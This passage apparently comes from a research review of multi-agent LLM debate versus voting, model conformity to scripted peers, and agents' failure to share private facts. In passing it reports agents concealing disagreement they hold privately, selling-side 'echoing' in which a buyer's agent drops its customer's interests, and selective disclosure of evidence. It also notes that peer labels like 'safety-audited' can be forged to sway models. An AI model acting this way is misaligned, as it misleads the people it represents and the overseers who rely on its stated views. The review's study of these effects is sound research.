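Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They tried three arrangements: every agent reads all the others' responses, each agent reads only some of them, or one central agent combines them all. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
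| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the best average for both models, and longer debates generally did worse than short ones when agents read each other's outputs directly. Debate beat voting on some benchmarks. On the medical questions, for example, Qwen scored up to 81.6% with debate and 79.4% with voting. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored about the same on the two benchmarks tested. Giving agents different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, also raised debate above voting on the medical questions, by about two points at most. With a similar mix of roles, debate scored well below voting on word problems.

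The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This also fits Hao and colleagues' finding that, among the changes peers caused, corrections only slightly outnumbered harmful reversals. But the theorem doesn't explain the results on simple arithmetic, where a single Qwen agent scored 81%, a vote among five copies scored 99%, and five rounds of debate among all five scored 67%. If debate had only made the agents' answers more alike, the final vote should have stayed near 81%, so the exchange probably made the individual agents less accurate.

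Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could improve if agents never abandoned a correct answer. Once an agent answered correctly, it kept that answer for the rest of the debate. With five rounds and every agent reading all the others' answers, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, well above voting. This method can't be used on real questions because it requires knowing the answer, so they also tested two practical substitutes. In one, agents kept an answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote on average.

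### Agreement without better answers

Debate can do harm even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, because it can remove disagreement, which is useful information. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how quickly disagreement disappears. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate with anonymous peers. Shu could check the verdicts by running the code. Before the debate, the majority was right in 65.3% of the cases that split four to three and in 85.5% of the others, so a close vote was a good sign that the majority might be wrong.

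One round of debate removed most of the dissent that could have signaled a wrong decision. Among the 291 cases in which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented in about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous. Judges failed to give readable verdicts mainly on disputed code, so these 291 cases were easier than the rest, and the figures may not hold for harder ones.

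Persuasion accounted for little of the change. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing their peers' responses, the rise in unanimity was 79.6% as large as in the full debate. Seven different models, each working alone, mostly moved towards the same verdicts. When the judges saw their peers' verdicts without the reasons, the figure was 91.5%, and adding the reasons made only a small further difference. Judges also followed randomly generated verdicts, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence.

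Debate made outside checks less effective because it reduced disagreement among the judges. Shu replaced one judge's vote on each piece of code with the result of running a fifth of the code's tests. In a panel of seven, changing one vote can alter the outcome only if the split is four to three. Shu tried this with each judge in turn, making 2,037 substitutions. Before the debate, eight of them changed the panel's decision, every time from wrong to right. After one round of debate, none did. A developer with such a check should therefore use it before the agents read one another's verdicts.

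### The opposing theorem

The martingale result depends on the assumption that a peer's answer is another draw from a belief like the agent's own, so it contains no information about the truth that the agent's belief lacks. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, drop this assumption and reach the opposite conclusion, that debate is more accurate than an initial majority vote.

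In their model, agents are uncertain about a *latent concept*, a way of understanding the task. For the zeros question, one concept might be "count the multiples of five" and another "count every factor of five". An agent estimates how likely each response would be under each concept and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. A detailed response that mentions the extra factor in 25 is much more likely under the second concept, so it can outweigh a bare answer, whereas in the Dirichlet model each response would add 1.

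Suppose an agent gives the right concept a probability of 0.4, and a peer's response is six times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one. The agent's belief in the right concept rises to (0.4 × 6) / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6), or 0.8. Hu and colleagues have this kind of improvement in mind, and their theorem assumes that at least one first-round response points to the right concept in this way.

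Hu and colleagues also assume that, once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent. This is much harder to defend for copies of one model. Suppose an agent's belief in the right concept is 0.8, and two peers make the same mistake, each giving a response that is three times as likely under the wrong concept. If the mistakes are independent, the agent should count both, and its belief falls to 0.31. If both come from a shared flaw, they count as one piece of evidence, and the belief should fall only to 0.57. An agent that assumes independence would then reject the right concept when it should accept it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases.

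Real agents may not weigh good evidence correctly either. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), an analysis of debates about mathematical problems, found that an agent's belief can move towards a wrong answer even when its peers' solutions contain useful information. Hu and colleagues reported that debate was more accurate than majority voting across several judging tasks, so it does help in some settings. Their theorem explains this improvement only to the extent that the agents were independent and weighed responses well.

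### Changing how agents debate

Other researchers accept the Dirichlet model as a description of ordinary debate but change the debate so that the theorem no longer applies. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all answers have equal weight. Each agent reports its confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers count for more. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected belief in the right answer goes up.

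In the example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose the peer's answer gets a weight of 1.5 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. With probability 0.6, the peer is right and the agent's belief in the correct answer rises to 4.5/6.5, or 0.692. With probability 0.4, the peer is wrong and the belief falls to 3/5.5, or 0.545. The average is 0.634, up from 0.6. If the agents were more confident when wrong, the same rule would lower the average.

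Language models often express too much confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained agents to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to take their peers' confidence into account. On two benchmarks not used in training, the trained agents beat a vote among untrained agents by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from the extra training rather than the confidence scores, so a better comparison is with agents trained to combine answers without the confidence reward. When both kinds of agent started from deliberately varied answers, the confidence reward added 2.2 points in one of the four comparisons and less than a point in the others.

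Zhu and colleagues also propose a second change, which is to start the debate with more varied answers. The harness collects ten answers and picks five that include as many different ones as possible. This keeps the martingale and drops only the assumption that a debate starts from a random set of answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91%.

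A group of debating agents may not adopt the right answer even when one of them proposes it. Suppose seven of ten initial answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Five answers chosen for variety will include all three wrong ones and only two right ones, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. The proof that variety helps relies on the assumption that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. In the experiments, debates with varied starts beat a plain vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but they also drew twice as many initial answers, so a vote over all ten would have been a fairer test.

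Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, drop the assumption that agents only count the answers they read. Their agents also assess the responses in a *private critique*, which adds some amount to each answer's count. If the critique gives the right answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises.

In the running example, suppose the critique adds a total of 1 to the counts, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. That is 0.2 more than the agent's belief of 0.6 would assign. The critique and the peer's answer each add 1, which raises the total from 5 to 7, so the expected belief rises by 0.2/7, to about 0.629. As the counts grow, the same critique changes the belief less. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain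 why debates often improve in the first rounds and then get worse.

One study used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to train models to compare solutions. A model solved a problem several times, read two of its own solutions and answered again, with a reward for right answers at both stages. Five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 56.7% on four sets of mathematics problems when they voted without debate, and 61.6% after one round of debate. Copies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning went from 54.2% to 53.6%, so debate helped only the agents that had practised comparing solutions. However, the debate used ten responses per problem, while the vote used five. The specially trained model reached 65.0% when it voted over 32 answers per problem on three of the sets and four on the other, but this took more compute than the debate.

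Holding a debate only when an agent seems to need one takes less computation. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that the two theorems describe different situations. Debate is neutral when all agents are in the same position, but it can help when one has a good answer that another lacks. In their system, a leading agent first answers alone. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest low confidence, it consults one peer at a time and revises. This breaks the symmetry condition because information flows only to the leader, and only on questions where its confidence is low.

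Yoa and colleagues report that this method matches the accuracy of full debate with about 1.3 times the tokens of a single agent. They also prove a minimum gain in accuracy over the leader alone. Suppose the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, a peer has the right answer on half of those, and reading that answer raises the leader's chance of being right by 0.2. Accuracy then rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that reading a right answer helps by a fixed amount, and that reading only wrong answers doesn't make the leader less accurate on average. Both assumptions depend on whether the leader can tell a good answer from a bad one.

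## When do agents conform to other agents?

In a debate, each agent's message depends on what the others wrote, so the pressure on any one agent changes from run to run. Researchers who study conformity avoid this by writing the peers' answers themselves. They can then show the agent exactly the group the experiment requires, such as six peers who all give the same wrong answer.

### From Asch's lines to multiple choice

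The design comes from experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran on people in the 1950s. A participant sat with seven to nine others and had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a target line. The right answer was obvious, but the others were working for Asch. They answered first, and on certain trials they all named the same wrong line. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), participants repeated the wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When one of the others gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

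In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard introduced the distinction between *informational influence*, which is treating other people's answers as evidence, and *normative influence*, which is giving in to pressure.

To run the test on a model, researchers ask it a question without other answers, then ask again with the scripted answers in the prompt and count how often it switches. Soffer and colleagues start the second attempt in a fresh context, so the model can't see its first answer. Qu and colleagues leave the first answer in the conversation, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models are more likely to keep a first answer they can see. Conformity rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

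### How many peers does it take?

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) reports an early large test called BenchForm, with 3,299 questions, 11 models and six scripted peers. When all six peers gave a wrong answer, the small model Qwen2-7B gave wrong answers to 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The figure was 28.9% for Qwen2-72B and 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

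Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority. In a version of the test where the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds but gave the right answer in the last one, Llama3-70B lost 69.9% of its correct answers with a majority of six peers and 32.6% with a majority of three. They count this as conformity, but a model that got the last question wrong was rejecting its peers' answer, probably because of their bad record. When one of the six peers disagreed with the others, Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9%.

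Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model saw only the answers of seven peers, and the results include only questions the model had answered correctly on its own. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer as more peers gave the right one.

| Peers giving the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
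|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion and above | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

One or two dissenters hardly affected small and medium-sized models, which conformed less only as the wrong answer lost its majority, much as if they were counting votes. Each additional dissenter made the largest models less likely to conform. None of the groups showed the steep drop in conformity that a single ally produced in Asch's participants, though the larger models conformed little to begin with.

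More capable models conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found that the frontier models they tested moved towards an invented consensus. They asked the same question many times, with and without the consensus, and compared the two distributions of answers, which guards against mistaking a model's ordinary variation for a response to its peers.

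### Misleading and correcting

The main Soffer experiment used only peers who were wrong, so it can't show whether models also follow peers who are right. Qu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six peers who were all right, all wrong, or mixed. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

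| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all wrong) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all right) |

Harmful changes rose by 47 percentage points when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, compared with a 19-point rise in corrections when they unanimously gave the right one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer without an explanation may create doubt without showing how to solve the problem. The comparison is also uneven because the right answer already had three votes in the mixed group used as the baseline, while each wrong answer had one, so unanimity added less support to the right answer than to the wrong one.

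Individual models varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were all right. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Qwen followed unanimous peers far more often than Gemma did, but neither model was much good at telling right peers from wrong ones.

Peers can also lead agents from one mistake to another. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models whose first answer was also wrong switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. These switches don't lower accuracy, but they replace varied mistakes with a shared one, which makes the correct answer less likely to win a vote.

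When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, asking models to reason step by step cut how often they abandoned a right answer from 63.9% to 36.5%, averaged over prompts that did and did not give one peer a senior job title. It also made models less likely to accept corrections. Asking models to reconsider at the end had a similar effect, lowering switches from right to wrong answers to 41.2% and accepted corrections from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both prompts mostly made models less likely to change their answers, whether peers were right or wrong, so a test that includes only wrong peers would overstate the prompts' value.

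### Group labels and the odd effect of an ally

Soffer and colleagues also tested whether the peers' group affects conformity. They told a model, for example, that it was in Group Blue and that other participants were in Group Blue or Group Green. In other versions, the groups were AI systems and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. Without group labels, models adopted the majority's wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the majority was from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it was from the other group.

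The arbitrary colors increased distrust the most. A wrong majority from the other color persuaded models only 4.2% of the time. A human majority persuaded them 11.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels. Group membership affects people in the same direction but much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with the other group.

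They then had one of the seven peers, the *ally*, give the right answer. That answer is evidence against the majority, so it should lower conformity whatever the ally's label.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A peer who gave the correct answer made little difference if it had the same label as the majority. But when the majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to follow the majority. In the version with humans and AI systems, a lone human with the right answer raised conformity to the AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%. One possible explanation is that the outsider makes it obvious that the model and the majority belong to the same group. When all seven peers are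 Blue, the label doesn't distinguish them from anyone until one is replaced by a Green peer. This would also explain why a correct answer from a member of the model's own group reduced conformity to a majority of outsiders.

These effects mostly disappeared when models explained their thinking before answering. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and an outsider's correction no longer backfired on average. Label effects therefore matter most where developers save money by having agents answer without reasoning first.

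### Experts, friends and other models

Agents' conformity depends more on a peer's apparent expertise than on the group the peer belongs to. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions, each with a line reporting how others had answered, such as "9 domain experts" answering no. They attributed these answers to experts, friends or other language models, and randomly made them correct half the time. Only the named source differed between conditions, so it accounts for any gap between them.

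When nine experts gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, models repeated it 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models gave it. Models answering alone got about 10 to 12% of these questions wrong, so the other language models' wrong answers probably had only a small effect. On moral questions, models repeated the experts' wrong answer 63.9% of the time and the language models' 38.7% of the time, but their error rates when answering alone were also much higher, at 13 to 38%. Friends had about as much influence as other models, so the experts had more influence because of their expertise, not because they were human.

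In a second experiment, a human and a language model disagreed with each other. The tested models rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they sided with the human in 81 to 95% of cases if the human was an expert, depending on the type of question, but in only 28 to 40% if the human was a friend.

Models cannot check the labels that describe their peers. Soffer and colleagues found that describing a wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, even when the prompt did not assign the model to a group. Describing the majority as lacking that status lowered conformity to 6.2%. Anyone who can write a peer's label can therefore change how much that peer influences the model, without adding any evidence.

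### Is it evidence or pressure?

All these tests put both a speaker and an answer in the prompt. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by writing "The answer is B" six times without attributing it to anyone. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the repeated answer was the wrong option it was already most likely to choose.

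| Text shown before the second attempt | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six wrong answers from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six wrong answers with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six wrong answers from an expert panel | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when Hu and Qu presented the lines without a speaker. It also remained when they reworded each line, but it almost disappeared when the lines named an option that didn't exist. When the repeated answer was right, the unattributed lines also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers. A line with no speaker can't put social pressure on anyone, so most of this is closer to informational influence. But the models were poor at weighing the information. In a test on two of the models, a single wrong line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of right answers, while one named speaker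 giving the same answer overturned 51.3%.

Some experiments find something like normative influence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested six models on two kinds of task. In the first, the motive for conforming was to judge accurately. In the second, it was to avoid conflict and gain acceptance, and up to five of the six models also conformed there. The paper's analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that the two kinds of conformity may have different causes.

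YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, assigned 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy and then had the group discuss it. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of the objectors did not oppose the policy in public. The prompts had told them that they wanted to fit in, but 52 to 92% still conformed when YS removed that instruction and the description of what everyone else seemed to think. When one speaker openly objected, seven of the eight models produced a wave of dissent in at most 26% of scenarios. The opinions were assigned, and the keyword-based scoring counted neutral statements as conformity. The results show that agents can hide a disagreement they have just stated in private, so a public discussion is a poor guide to what they would answer alone.

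### Taking over a partner's role

Agents can also copy how a partner behaves. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between a buying agent and a selling agent. In one case, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term *echoing* for when an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner. The Asch tests measure only whether an agent changes its answer to a question.

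Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates in sales settings ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of sale. Echoing began around the seventh or eighth turn on average. Reasoning made little difference, with rates of 32.8% for models that reasoned and 37.7% for those that didn't. The models most prone to echoing still did it when instructed to represent only the customer's interests. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal, so a developer who checked only for completion would miss the echoing.

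The late start suggests that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. An agent's own text may add to the problem, because any message it writes in the seller's voice stays in its history. Requiring each agent to state its role in a separate field before every message reduced echoing to 9%. This test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations, so the 70% and 9% rates cover different sets of models.

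### From scripted peers to real ones

Soffer and colleagues defend scripted peers by arguing that a model receives only text, so an answer written by a researcher looks the same to it as one written by a live agent. This is a good argument that the tests measure how a model responds to a given set of answers, but they don't measure how often real agents produce such a set. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent that is right should rarely face six copies that all chose the same wrong option.

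Agents that are wrong often have no correct peer to conform to. Hao and colleagues studied groups of GPT-4o agents. Of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. A single correct peer also helped very little. When the researchers chose the answers of four peers, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

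Real peers also give reasons, so tests that show only a peer's answer may understate how persuasive a wrong peer can be. Hao and colleagues showed models a single wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible argument written for that question. Adding the argument raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the increases are more informative than the rates.

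### Why conformity isn't learning

A simple calculation shows why an agent can conform often and learn little. Suppose an agent is right on 70% of questions, and its peers agree on an answer that is also right 70% of the time, independently of the agent. The peers are right and the agent wrong on 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of questions. The reverse is true on another 21%. If the agent accepts corrections at rate b and gives up right answers at rate h, its accuracy changes by

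0.21 × (b − h).

An agent that conforms often has high b and high h, but its gain depends only on the difference between them. With Qwen2.5-7B's rates under unanimous peers, the agent gains 0.21 × (0.982 − 0.955), or about 0.6 percentage points. With Gemma-2-9B's rates, it loses 2.8 points, so an agent that resists its peers doesn't necessarily judge their answers well either. These figures are only illustrative, because the two rates come from questions of different difficulty. If the agent and its peers share mistakes, they disagree on fewer than 42% of questions, which leaves even less to gain.

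The GPT-4o agents were slightly selective about which peer answers they adopted. Their individual accuracy on disputed questions was 45.9% after reading their peers' answers and reasons, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But a majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and exchanging reasons used 57% more tokens.

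## Do agents use information that only a peer holds?

If an agent could have reached a peer's answer alone, researchers need a control run to separate the peer's influence from the effect of a second attempt. Invented facts largely avoid this problem. Suppose only one agent reads that a supplier took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. No model could know this from training, so another agent that uses the fact must have got it from the first. The second agent could still pick the right option by luck, but researchers can measure how often that happens before the agents talk. These tests also give peers the best chance to be useful, because each one has information the others lack.

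### Clues that mislead until the group pools them

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden-profile task* in 1985. In this task, the clues that all group members share favour one option, but the full set favours another. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which five agents choose between two job candidates. Each clue is one positive finding about a candidate, and all findings count equally.

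| Findings | For candidate A | For candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| In the briefing that everyone reads | 3 | 1 |
| In each agent's private notes | 1 | 2 |
| Visible to one agent before discussion | 4 | 3 |
| Held by all five agents together | 8 | 11 |

Each agent that counts correctly will choose A, so a vote before the discussion will be unanimous and wrong. Voting beat debate on ordinary benchmarks, but here the group can find the right answer only if its members exchange facts. People find this hard too. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control such discussions, cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time discussing information they all had than information only one member had.

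### Groups against one fully informed agent

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway.

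Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Human groups went from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when GPT-4.1 had all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with all the facts for people, and about a third for GPT-4.1.

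Newer models have the same problem. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model answered 89.7% of the tasks correctly when it had every fact, but groups of the same model voted for the right option in only 24.6% of discussions.

### The holder doesn't say it

To find out where the facts were lost, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks.

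| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once every fact was shared, both models nearly always chose correctly, so the main failure was that agents did not share facts that only they held. Gemini's large gain from summaries suggests that its agents also overlooked facts that others had mentioned.

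Asking agents to share information helped less than making them share it. On the three tasks also given to people, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when the prompt told agents that their information might differ, and to 46.7% when it asked them to share everything. Longer discussions didn't help, and the score with 20 rounds was 13.3%. *AsymPuzl* (2025) also found that most agents in a two-agent puzzle did not share everything they had, even though they could.

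Imel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the missing facts and found that agents in the DeepSeek discussions stated private facts in full only 1.7% of the time. This figure understates what the agents shared, because text matching misses paraphrases. But a fresh copy of the model was right 25.6% of the time after reading the whole transcript, compared with 35.9% when it read no notes, so the transcripts can't have contained much of the useful evidence. Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending an option raised a transcript reader's accuracy by 30.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, but made no detectable difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

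Agents also choose which facts to reveal. In the hiring task, Mansuri and colleagues let each agent disclose one private note per round. Reasoning models mostly disclosed notes that supported their own current answer, which was usually wrong at the start. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, disclosed enough evidence more often but used it less well. It still gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

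HiddenBench may exaggerate the value of some remedies. Its shared facts always point to a wrong option, so any push against the leading option will tend to help, even if nobody learns a new fact. The exchange procedure in the table provides such a push by asking each agent why the current favourite may be wrong. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent is a similar push, and it raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, though the same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Imel and colleagues built tasks in which the misleading facts could be private. When they were, and the useful facts were shared, a reader whose notes prioritised the rarest facts was right only 18 to 40% of the time.

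### The listener doesn't ask

An agent may not know which of its facts a peer needs until the peer asks. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gave one agent an error code and another a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries, and limited messages to 64 tokens. When the manual holder had to send entries without knowing the code, its message enabled the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the agent with the code spoke first, two Qwen models got all 100 right. Both procedures also scored 100 when the manual holder knew the code from the start, so the gain came from the other agent's question.

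Agents sometimes fail to ask, even when the procedure gives them a turn to do so. The small model Gemma-4-E4B left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases, and its teams got slightly fewer right with the question step (35) than without it (37). Writing the manual more compactly removed the need to ask, because the whole table then fitted into one message.

Agents can also lose information by exchanging conclusions instead of facts. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match, and neither learns anything from the other's report. If they exchange the connector types instead, they can tell whether the two match. In a larger test of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the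 specifications gave it in all 60. Debates in which agents share only answers and confidence scores have the same weakness.

### The listener gives it too little weight

A model can also receive facts from its peers and give them too little weight. In one set of tests, Imel and colleagues gave a model every fact and tagged each with the agents who had stated it. The private facts supported the right answer, while all four agents held the misleading ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. For two smaller models, removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 14 points, and assigning the tags to facts at random helped almost as much.

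The models evidently gave more weight to a fact when more agents had stated it, even though the researchers had given all four agents the same sentence. This weighting helps when the widely shared facts are the useful ones, and in that case removing the tags lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10.6 points.

Some listeners fail to process what they receive. When Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries, it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it was allowed to reason for longer. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a broader version of this problem, in which agents worked out who should talk to whom but then failed to compute the right answer from the data they exchanged.

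### The group settles too early

An agent that has noticed a problem can still go along with the others before anyone shares the decisive facts. Mansuri and colleagues describe this with three rates. The withholding rate c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalization rate a is how often its private answer then changes too. The net correction rate γ is how much more often agents that see disagreement move to the right answer than away from it.

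When nearly everyone is wrong, a correct minority grows if corrections outpace conversions, which means (1 − c)γ > ca. This gives a critical withholding rate of

c* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, with γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the minority dies out.

Teams of nine models gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above this threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain. Switching off a model's reasoning also increased the gain, mainly because agents became less likely to adopt the majority's answer privately. The private answers came from a separate prompt that promised not to show them to the group, so they may not reflect settled beliefs.

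The model's three rates leave out the facts that agents hold. The model underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong start, and the recoveries it missed occurred when agents had shared their private clues. When the researchers made agents always state their private answer, only one of the four language models tested, GPT-4o-mini, improved. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private, so stating those answers openly could not make up for clues that nobody had shared.

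### Following the expert or meeting in the middle

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams use an expert member's knowledge. Teams of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent in each team received NASA's ranking and the reasons for it. Each team consisted of four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. A team could have matched its expert by adopting that agent's ranking, but after four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79% larger than the expert's. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, as the team's error was still 82% larger.

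The transcripts suggest that this happens because agents compromise with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one, an agent wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better, although these are correlations. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert. Compromising did protect teams when one member tried to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted its influence.

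On question-answering benchmarks, where stronger models worked together and a different member might be right each time, naming the expert did help.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
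| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is", but that figure compares teams that were not told with the last column. Teams that were told beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers picked the expert for each question by checking which model had done best on it, and a real team would not have that information.

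### Finding out which peer to ask

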